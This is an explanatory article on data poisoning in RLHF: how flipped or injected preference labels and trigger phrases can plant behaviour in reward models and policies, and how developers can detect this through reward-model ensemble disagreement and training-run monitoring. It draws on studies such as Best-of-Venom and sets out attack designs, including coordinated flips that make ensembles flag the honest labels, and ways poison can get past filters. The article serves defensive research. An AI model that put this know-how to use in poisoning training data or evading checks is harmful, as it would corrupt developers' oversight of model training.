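# Detecting poisoned reward signals through reward-model disagreement and training anomalies

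## How a reward signal is learned, poisoned and checked

Developers usually finish training a language model by having it maximise a learned score. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model, called the policy, is then trained to write answers that score highly. Anyone who can tamper with the comparisons can therefore steer the policy without direct access to it. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning, and they have tried two broad ways to detect it. One is to train several reward models separately and look for items on which they disagree. The other is to monitor the reinforcement learning run for gains in reward that come from a narrow kind of content.

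### From comparisons to a score

Before RLHF, developers pretrain a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it follows instructions. In RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator (a person or another AI model) marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. Annotators compare responses instead of writing them because, as Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label records only which response is better, so both may be wrong.

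A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the scores of two items into the probability that a judge picks one over the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

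The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the method, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

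$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. It then predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0) \approx 0.73$. If the label favours A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and the next training step widens the gap between the scores. If the label favours B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the step narrows the gap. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If A is in fact the better answer, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and a false label pushes the gap almost three times as hard as the true label would.

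This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so raw scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. A model that scores two answers 7.0 and 6.0 agrees exactly about the pair with one that scores them 2.0 and 1.0, even though their raw scores are five points apart. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small penalty that draws the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which gives different models a common zero point. Without a step like this, a measure of disagreement includes offsets between models that have no bearing on which answer they prefer.

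The policy's training runs as a loop. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model it started from, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to that model. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit a faulty reward, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it does not address the fault. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Poisoned comparisons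 can corrupt DPO training too, and a defender then has no separate reward model to inspect.

### What an attacker can change

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in some existing comparisons without changing the text. Data injection adds new comparisons, as the Best-of-Venom attack did to make a reward model favour certain target words. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping limits the attacker to pairs already in the dataset. They add that injection allows any text, but that earlier theory suggests the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset.

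Yang and colleagues also proved that, for DPO with a simple class of policies, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters. Reward models that are linear in their inputs have a similar property, which the example above shows in one dimension. The flip changed a pull of 0.27 one way into a pull of 0.73 the other way, a change of exactly 1, and it would be 1 at any other gap too. An attacker who knows the dataset can therefore work out beforehand which flips would add up to the desired effect, although the search is computationally hard in general.

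An attacker can apply either kind of change to a whole topic or tie it to a trigger, which is a word, phrase or style in the prompt that switches on the planted behaviour. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." They flipped the labels of comparisons whose prompts contained it, so that the reward model would learn to favour the harmful answer only when the trigger was present. According to *GREAT* (2025), other triggers have ranged from rare words to ordinary phrases, syntax and style. A known trigger is easy to confirm, but a defender seldom knows which trigger to test. The procedure in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) scores a pair of answers with and without the trigger in the prompt and checks whether the ranking reverses.

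The amount of poison an attacker needs varies widely. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached nearly 100% success on safety data for a language model by flipping 0.3% of the labels, but in other domains, such as simulated control, they often needed to flip between 1% and 10%. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had little effect on the final policy. The attack succeeded only when the attacker had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning stage, where 2% of the refusal examples was enough. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained using DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned ranked the attacker's answer higher on nearly all of those pairs but only sometimes produced such answers on new prompts.

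These results conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which labels to flip, and judged success by whether particular outcomes rose or fell. Sanderson and colleagues flipped labels at random and required the finished policy to comply with harmful requests. A developer can therefore learn little about the danger from the poison rate alone, and a reward model can learn a false preference that never appears in the policy's behaviour.

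### Who could do it

The obvious way to poison a reward signal is through its annotators. Wu and colleagues consider attackers who sign up on a crowdwork site, get hired through an outsourcing firm, bribe existing annotators, or open fake accounts. They add that preferences have no ground truth, so even someone who reads every comparison cannot reliably tell a malicious label from an unusual opinion.

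Developers also depend on outside suppliers. Lambert describes vendors who deliver labels in weekly batches and charge about $500,000 for a smaller contract, and notes that many newer teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models. Those teams inherit any faults in the data or model they use, as does anyone who downloads a faulty public dataset.

The training software itself can poison a customer's preference data without adding a trigger or any new text. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) built a platform that accepts clean comparisons, uses a classifier to find those about hate speech, and flips their labels before training the reward model.

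### Where a defender can look

Overall accuracy is a poor first check for poisoning. In the experiment by Entezami and Naseh, a small reward model built on GPT-2 ranked 66.7% of test comparisons correctly after clean training, 65.6% after training with a quarter of the hate-speech labels flipped, and 63.4% with all of them flipped. Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of 25 clean reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and accuracy within a group had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 points, so a one-point drop would not raise suspicion.

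A defender therefore has to look at individual items. The comparisons are available before reinforcement learning begins, so the defender can check whether reward models agree with the recorded labels. The idea is older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces it to network security, where researchers cleaned training data by taking votes among models that were each trained on a subset, or by measuring how much the predictions of an ensemble (several models for the same task) varied. The method works best when the poison reaches only some of the models, so each is given its own part of the data. If all the models have learned the same poison, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

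Once the policy is training, it produces new responses that no annotator has seen. A defender can score these with several reward models and see how much the scores differ. This is useful because the policy would exploit a planted flaw, if there is one, in these responses. The last option is to monitor how fast the reward rises during training, when it jumps, and what kind of response accounts for the jump. That needs only one reward model, but the warning comes late, since the policy has by then begun to learn the behaviour the flaw rewards.

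### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well any such detector works: the share of poisoned items it flags (the detection rate) and the share of clean items it flags (the false-positive rate). Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is almost meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

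Even the pair of numbers can mislead, because clean items vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Take 100,000 comparisons with a poison rate of 1%, and a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 flagged comparisons, 800 are poisoned, or about 14%. At a poison rate of 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty of the same detector's flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct at a poison rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.8%.

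Even when precision is low, it is often reasonable for the developer to delete everything flagged and accept the loss of some clean data. But this leaves 200 poisoned comparisons among 94,250, a rate of 0.21%, which is not far below the 0.3% that was enough for Wu and colleagues. It also removes 4,950 clean comparisons, which are unlikely to be a random sample. They will tend to be unusual and may include minority opinions that the developer wanted to keep.

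When the detector judges whole training runs, each run counts as one data point, and experimenters can seldom do many runs. Even zero false alarms in ten clean runs is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 25%.

Both rates also depend on who supplied the poison. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that look up documents before answering, repeats the standard view that testing a defence only against older attacks establishes nothing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports this view with attacks tailored to each of 12 well-known language-model defences, all of which were fully or substantially broken. A detection rate measured on random label flips is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of performance against an adaptive attacker.

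### Why a flag is not yet a diagnosis

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement among honest annotators. In the earlier example, with a score difference of 1, it predicts that 27% of them pick the lower-scoring answer, so labels that contradict the reward model are common even without poisoning. *Lecture 8* of the same course on RLHF adds that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is presented, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can fit all three labels, so any detector that looks for conflict will find it there.

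Ordinary annotation errors also degrade the data. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches in a contract than of later ones because of quality problems, and describes systematic biases such as favouring long answers or judging an answer by its opening. Mistakes made by a tired annotator can look identical in the records to labels from a bribed one.

Ordinary reward hacking, in which the policy earns high reward by exploiting a flaw that nobody planted, raises the same alarms as poisoning during reinforcement learning. In experiments with no attacker, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that performed almost equally on familiar data disagreed more and more as training moved the policy away from that data. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants rewarded for helpfulness overused stock answer formats.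 On a chart of reward against training steps, such habits can look the same as planted ones. To attribute a habit to poisoning, a developer needs further evidence, such as flagged comparisons that share an annotator, a delivery batch or an odd phrase, or a behaviour that disappears after retraining without those comparisons.

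## Best-of-Venom: a poisoned reward model compared with a clean one

Researchers can measure how far poison shifts a reward model's judgements by comparing the model with one trained on the same data without the poison. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Best-of-Venom* while studying an attack that makes a language model praise or disparage a chosen name. They did not build a detector, and their models are small and dated, but they published enough numbers to work out much of what a detector would have measured.

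### How the attack worked

Best-of-Venom poisoned two public preference datasets. One was a subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF with about 44,000 comparisons of an assistant's replies. The other was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with about 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on Reddit answers. The targets were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Each had a positive and a negative version, making 24 attacks across the two datasets. The attacks used no trigger, so a successful one would insert the target's name into answers to any prompt.

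To write the poison, the team gave the language model PaLM 2 a reply that people had preferred, and asked for a similar one that worked in the name with the desired sentiment. They then added three kinds of comparison to the dataset:

- the poisoned reply beats the reply that people had rejected;
- the poisoned reply beats a version with the opposite sentiment;
- the rejected reply beats the version with the opposite sentiment.

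The last two kinds train the reward model to take sentiment into account. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF without those two kinds ranked the poisoned reply above the preferred one 99.6% of the time, but they favoured the name almost as strongly when the sentiment was wrong.

In total, the team added 2,000 comparisons to HH-RLHF (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to SHP (1%). They also put poisoned replies into the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, at rates of 2.3% and 5.1%.

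For reinforcement learning they used best-of-N selection, which is simpler than PPO. The policy writes 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy is fine-tuned on the top-scoring ones. The team repeated this three times. Selection of this kind can amplify a rare habit very quickly. If 3% of a policy's replies mention Shell, the chance that at least one of 32 independent replies does so is

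$$1 - 0.97^{32} \approx 0.62$$

A reward model that always favoured the name would therefore put it in 62% of the next round's training examples.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of replies that named the target with the intended sentiment rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded (11 of the 12 positive ones and 7 of the 12 negative ones). In nine of the positive attacks, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers to test prompts. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not reveal the poison, since it was 71.8% on HH-RLHF with or without it and went from 72.6% to 72.7% on SHP.

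These experiments used FLAN-T5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the policy. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried a related attack on 22 newer models, using DPO, a trigger phrase and HH-RLHF data with 3% poison. Averaged over four target names, the trigger raised mentions of the target by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another, and larger models were not reliably safer.

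### Could a filter have caught the text?

Baumgärtner and colleagues compared poisoned and preferred replies by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and by shared word sequences. Both measures showed high similarity, which is unsurprising because PaLM 2 was given the preferred reply when it generated the poisoned one. The team concluded that anomaly detection or clustering could not easily filter out the poisoned data, but they did not test a filter.

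Best-of-Venom reports data that gives some reason to doubt that the poisoned comparisons would go unnoticed. On SHP, the divergence between word distributions, where zero means identical, was 0.108 between preferred and rejected replies but 0.319 between preferred and poisoned ones. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.151 and 0.271. Every added comparison also contains the target name at least once, so counting names might have exposed a brand that suddenly appeared in 2,000 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, where each original comparison has its own prompt, the added ones would also have shown up as repeated prompts. Some of the poisoned text is also absurd, such as a reply to a question about major battles of the American Civil War that offers the Pfizer vaccine as a good example.

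So a filter might well have worked against this particular poison, but it would not work against every kind. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that word counts and a language-model judge caught every example containing a planted nonsense word, but less than 6% of a subtler poison that never named its target. Harsher filtering can help against other attacks, but it discards most of the data. When Fu and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of a preference dataset, the drop that one attack caused in a model's helpfulness score shrank from 48 points to 8.

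### Reading the results as a disagreement test

Baumgärtner and colleagues had both reward models rank the same pairs of replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the first-named reply higher. The rows with poisoned replies are averages over the six names and both sentiments.

| Pair | HH-RLHF, clean model | HH-RLHF, poisoned model | SHP, clean model | SHP, poisoned model |
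|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over rejected | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Poisoned over rejected | 57.7 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 94.7 |
| Poisoned over preferred | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |

The last row is the most informative because it compares the poisoned reply with one that people liked. On HH-RLHF, the clean model ranked the poisoned reply higher in 22.2% of these pairs and the poisoned model did so in 87.8%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 65.6% of the pairs. On SHP, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 25.1%, and the maximum consistent with the two models' rates is 45.5%.

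The signal is weaker on SHP because the clean model already ranked most of the poisoned replies above the preferred ones. A poisoned model that favours the same replies agrees with the clean model on those pairs, so poisoning can reverse the ranking in the attacker's favour only in the remaining 35.3%. A plausible reason for the difference between the datasets is that text polished by PaLM 2 often reads better than a Reddit answer, even with an advertisement in it. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the poisoned reply was longer in 77% of the HH-RLHF pairs but only 57% of the SHP pairs.

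A defender who suspects a particular name can avoid this problem by comparing praise with criticism. Given a positive and a negative reply that both mentioned the name, the clean SHP model picked the positive one 46.5% of the time, close to chance, while the poisoned SHP models picked their target sentiment 91.7% of the time. The defender doesn't need to guess the exact name. When the team replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell, the poisoned models still ranked the altered reply above the preferred one in 63.8% of HH-RLHF pairs and 75.4% of SHP pairs. Using less poison doesn't necessarily hide the attack either, since halving the amount in HH-RLHF lowered the 87.8% figure in the table only to 86.2%.

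The false-alarm rate is unknown because Baumgärtner and colleagues did not report how often the two models disagreed about ordinary comparisons. The disagreement rate can't be inferred from the models' equal accuracy, because two models that are each right 71.8% of the time could make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 56% of the pairs.

A simpler check would be to flag every label the clean model disagrees with. This would have flagged an estimated 48% of the poison in HH-RLHF and 39% in SHP, weighting the results by the number of added comparisons of each kind. But the clean model also disagreed with 28% and 27% of the labels, respectively, on ordinary comparisons it had not trained on. At those rates, only about one flag in 70 on SHP would be correct. The clean SHP model disagreed with 20% of the labels that ranked a poisoned reply above a rejected one, a lower rate than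 for honest labels.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports a similar weakness for image generators. Detectors that flagged preference pairs with unusually low rewards or reward differences caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a false-positive rate of 5%, hardly better than flagging at random.

Strong disagreement is also a poor predictor of whether an attack will reach the policy. On HH-RLHF, the clean and poisoned models differed by about 65 points for positive attacks and 67 points for negative ones. Yet all six positive attacks ended above 99%, while two of the six negative ones stayed below 2%.

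Baumgärtner and colleagues designed the poison to resemble good replies so that it would get past text filters. They did not try to hide it from a second reward model. An attacker who expected a comparison with a clean model might look for content that the clean model already ranks highly.

### What the training run displayed

Best-of-Venom plots the reward for each name and sentiment, which rose from round to round. Reward should rise in any working run, so the increase is not evidence of poisoning. The content of the replies was much more revealing. For six of the attacks, this table tracks the percentage of replies that mentioned the name with the target sentiment.

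| Attack | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Shell, positive, HH-RLHF | 13.9 | 71.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Antifa, negative, HH-RLHF | 1.9 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 55.7 |
| Refugees, positive, SHP | 8.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Coca Cola, positive, SHP | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Pfizer, negative, HH-RLHF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

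A monitor that only counted names would have detected most of the successful attacks without judging sentiment. In the negative attack on Planned Parenthood, 99.8% of the final HH-RLHF model's replies named the organisation, but only 75.2% disparaged it. Three rounds are too few to establish exactly when exploitation began. Later experiments did so by measuring at many more steps.

Normal replies seldom mention any one name, which should keep false alarms down. Across 8,552 test prompts from HH-RLHF, the clean models of Fu and colleagues typically named Starbucks no more than three times and Trump fewer than 40 times, so a jump to 20% would be hard to miss. Still, a monitor has to watch thousands of names, and an innocent change in the prompts could make some names more common.

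Counting names in answers to ordinary prompts would be almost useless against an attack that uses a trigger. When Fu and colleagues left the trigger out of the prompt, most of their poisoned models mentioned the target about as often as clean ones did, within two percentage points.

### Asking the clean model to choose

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested whether a clean reward model would have made the same selections. They had the clean model re-rank the replies that the poisoned policy wrote at each stage. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model put few replies with the target name at the top, even though such replies were available and the poisoned model favoured them. It began to select them only once they made up a majority of the candidates.

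If 98% of a policy's replies mention the name, then all 32 candidates mention it in about half of all batches ($0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$), and even the clean reward model has to pick one that does. The two models' top choices would then look similar, and a defender who compared only those choices could wrongly conclude that there was no poisoning. For the positive refugees attack on HH-RLHF, this comparison was useful only for a short time, because mentions rose from 20% to 79% between the first and second rounds.

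A defender could keep the comparison useful for longer by saving replies from before reinforcement learning and having the clean model rank them against new ones. This would probably work better on HH-RLHF than on SHP, because the clean model ranked an ordinary preferred reply above a poisoned one 78% of the time on HH-RLHF but only 35% of the time on SHP.

The re-ranking was a simulation, and the policy was not trained on the clean model's choices. In the later rounds, the clean model was therefore ranking outputs from a policy that the poisoned model had already shaped. If the clean model had made the selections from the start, the name would probably not have spread so far.

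### Keeping the data sources apart

Developers often fine-tune the policy on the preferred replies in a preference dataset and train the reward model on the same dataset's comparisons. If that dataset is poisoned, the policy learns to produce the name occasionally, and the reward model learns to favor replies that contain it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the two stages.

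They supported this with two thresholds taken from their fully poisoned runs. Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model already mentioned the name in the right sentiment more than 5.3% of the time. Judging by the counts from Fu and colleagues, a clean model would seldom mention a brand name in the right sentiment that often. An attack generally needed a reward model that ranked the poisoned reply above the preferred one in at least 82.8% of pairs. This second threshold is only a rough guide, since one attack succeeded at 71.4% and three attacks on SHP failed with reward models above 82.8%.

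Best-of-Venom never trained a policy using fine-tuning data and reward-model data from separate sources, but Sanderson and colleagues later ran similar experiments. Before reinforcement learning, the poisoned fine-tuning data made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. PPO with a clean reward model then reduced compliance to nearly zero. A poisoned reward model also had little effect on its own, so separate sources seem to be a real obstacle for an attacker who controls only one of them.

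The protection does not extend to DPO. In the same study, flipping the labels on 2% of the comparisons made the attack completely successful on a small model, without any poisoned fine-tuning data. A clean reward model could still help inspect the resulting model if the trigger was known. In one test of a DPO-trained model, the clean reward model gave replies an average score of 1.14 without the trigger and −5.23 with it.

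Separation is also harder to arrange than it sounds, because datasets with different names often share material. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular post-training datasets for language models through 430 datasets. In 17 of the 83, more than 1% of the content was duplicated, and in one it was 46%, because the developers had unknowingly included overlapping sources. Developers also pool preference data. The dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, combines public comparisons from many sources. Its developers removed duplicates across all of them, which prevents double counting but leaves one copy of any poisoned comparison.

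A developer who compares a reward model with another one therefore has to trace where both sets of training data came from, in case they share a poisoned source. A developer with only one dataset can instead split it into parts and train a model on each.

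## Ten reward models that re-score the labels they were trained on

Splitting a dataset leaves each reward model with less training data. A developer could instead train several models on the full dataset and check which recorded labels their predictions contradict. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They were looking for annotators' mistakes rather than attacks, but the same procedure could also detect poisoning. It should find scattered wrong labels fairly well, but it will probably miss wrong labels that are all biased in the same direction.

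### Two numbers for each comparison

The team used HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 comparisons, and set a tenth of it aside for testing. All ten models were built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained on the same comparisons, each in a different random order. Every model then scored both answers in every comparison. For comparison $i$, model $m$ gives the gap

$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_{i,\text{chosen}}) - r_m(x_i, y_{i,\text{rejected}})$$

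The team calls this gap the preference strength and summarises it over $M = 10$ models by its mean and standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(d_{i,m} - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

Because each gap is a difference, the models' different zero points cancel out.

A mean well above zero supports the recorded label, and a mean near zero suggests an ambiguous pair. A mean below zero suggests that the label is wrong, because the models on average score the rejected answer higher. About 25% of the training comparisons had a mean below zero, even though every model had trained on them.

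In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Across the ten reward models, the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of −5.86 gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.3%. For an ambiguous pair, where both replies asked what kind of running the user had in mind, the mean gap was 0.0027 and the standard deviation 0.22.

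The standard deviation is a poor guide to wrong labels, and the useful disagreement here is between the ensemble and the annotator. When the team sorted the comparisons by their mean, the standard deviation was high at both ends and lower in the middle, so strongly supported labels had a large one too. A large standard deviation also doesn't imply that the models prefer different answers. Among ten numbers, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so in the studying example all ten models must have scored the sensible advice higher.

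### How often a flag is right

To check the method, Wang and colleagues sorted the held-out comparisons by their mean, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's labels matched the recorded ones for 16.4% of the group with the lowest means, 54.4% of the comparisons with means near zero, and 95.6% of the group with the highest. If GPT-4's labels were correct, most of the strongest flags were too, but a flag just below zero was about as likely to be wrong as right. The lowest group is about 3% of the held-out data, so a developer who flagged everything below zero would flag many correct labels.

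False alarms would be a bigger problem in detecting poison. If 1% of comparisons were poisoned and a quarter of the clean ones had a mean below zero, fewer than 4% of the flagged comparisons would be poisoned, even if the method caught all the poison.

The GPT-4 check also used comparisons that the ten models had not trained on, so it doesn't measure how well models judge labels they have already learned from. A developer with one suspect dataset would need to know that.

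### Flipping, softening or removing suspect labels

Wang and colleagues sorted the training set by the ten models' mean score for each label, divided it into ten equal parts, and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out comparisons, the models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Accuracy improved when the team flipped the labels in the two lowest parts and trained again.

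Another remedy was to soften the labels, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, this loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. Widening the gap further increases the loss. Softening also reduced the harm from the lowest part.

To see the effect of leaving data out, the team trained on progressively larger subsets, starting with the data that had the highest means. Accuracy did not fall with longer training as long as the subset contained no wrong labels. When the subsets started with the lowest-mean data instead, it took a large amount of good data to overcome the bad data.

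The corrections also made reinforcement learning more stable. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the uncorrected reward model moved away from their starting point quickly and erratically late in the run, while those trained on the corrected models drifted steadily. GPT-4 judged the policies from the corrected models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary ones.

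Flipping did less well in a later test. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) repeated the method with eight reward models that differed in their random seeds, cleaned four datasets, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each using DPO. The table gives the average score a separate reward model assigned to the policy's answers. For the last column, Yeh and Li replaced the eight reward models with six public ones and removed a comparison if more than half of the six contradicted its label.

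| Dataset | No cleaning | Eight models, remove | Eight models, flip | Six public models, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 |

Removing flagged labels beat flipping them on three of the four datasets, but the advantage of removal over no cleaning was small, even though Yeh and Li tried four cut-offs and reported the best. They point out that flipping corrupts any flagged label that was right, and can't help if both answers are bad or the prompt is too vague to answer well. The public models did best on every dataset. That may be because they had learned from different data, but they were also among the strongest available. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not calculate a detection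 rate or a false-positive rate.

Asking the annotators may not reveal whether a flagged label was altered, either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people noticed only 9% of the time. A developer who suspects tampering should therefore have someone compare both answers again without seeing the recorded label.

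### Why coordinated poison can pass

Random errors are easy to find because the correct labels around them outnumber them. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons are about one topic, and that they are so similar that a reward model gives the better answer the same lead, $g$, in all of them. If a share $q$ of their labels is wrong, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -(1-q)\log\sigma(g) - q\log\sigma(-g)$$

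This is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 1-q$, which gives

$$g = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If an attacker flips 800 labels chosen at random from the whole dataset, about eight of them will fall within the topic, compared with all 800 if the attacker targets the topic.

| | Wrong labels in the topic | Lead of the better answer, $g$ | Gap for a flipped label | Gap for an honest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 flips scattered at random | about 8 of 1,000 | 4.8 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
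| 800 flips aimed at the topic | 800 of 1,000 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

At the same 0.8% poison rate, the method flags the flipped labels in the first row but the 200 honest labels in the second. A developer who then flips or removes those honest labels completes the attack.

Training ten models instead of one doesn't change this. The gap that model $m$ gives to comparison $i$ can be written as

$$d_{i,m} = s_i + b_i + e_{i,m}$$

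where $s_i$ is the gap that clean data would have produced, $b_i$ is the shift caused by the poison, and $e_{i,m}$ is the variation that comes from the order of training. Averaging over more models shrinks the last term, but $b_i$ is much the same in all of them because they share their data. The standard deviation measures only $e_{i,m}$, so the models can be unanimous and wrong.

Real reward models carry what they learn from one topic to another, so honest labels on other topics would partly counteract the attack, and the tipping point need not be exactly half. But an attacker who uses a rare trigger or promotes a seldom-mentioned name has few honest labels to outnumber. Going by the figures from Baumgärtner and colleagues, an ensemble of their poisoned HH-RLHF models would contradict about 9% of the labels that favoured a poisoned reply over a rejected one, and 28% of the ordinary labels,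 so it would be less likely to flag these poisoned comparisons than clean ones.

The formula also explains why reward models tolerate random errors. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, $g$ shrinks but stays positive, so the model still prefers the better answer. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that random flips reduce a reward model's confidence long before they reduce its accuracy. In Wu's experiments, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The small model's average gap halved at 16% random flips, and a larger model's halved at 33%.

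Deliberately chosen flips do more damage than the same number of random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the small model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped labels had the largest gaps. The ensemble mean is also least informative about whether a label is wrong when the gap is small.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, found a similar contrast for DPO with a simple class of policies. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. The divergence was 0.041 for random flips and 0.155 when they flipped the pairs whose two answers differed most in their numerical features. They also explain that methods that give less weight to high-loss comparisons can fail because, once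 a model has fitted the poisoned labels, honest comparisons that contradict them can have a high loss too.

Their own defence removes the pairs whose answers differ most, without trying to identify wrong labels. Swapping a pair's labels doesn't change how much its answers differ. Removing these pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. Against random flips, the divergence fell only from 0.041 to 0.039, and about 30% of the removed pairs were poisoned, the same as in the whole dataset. Removal alone also failed against an attacker who chose flips to steer the policy towards a particular target.

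Softening suspect labels is unlikely to do better. *The Alignment Illusion* argues that, for image generators, regularisation weakens a poisoned preference without changing its direction, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

### Two models that select each other's training data

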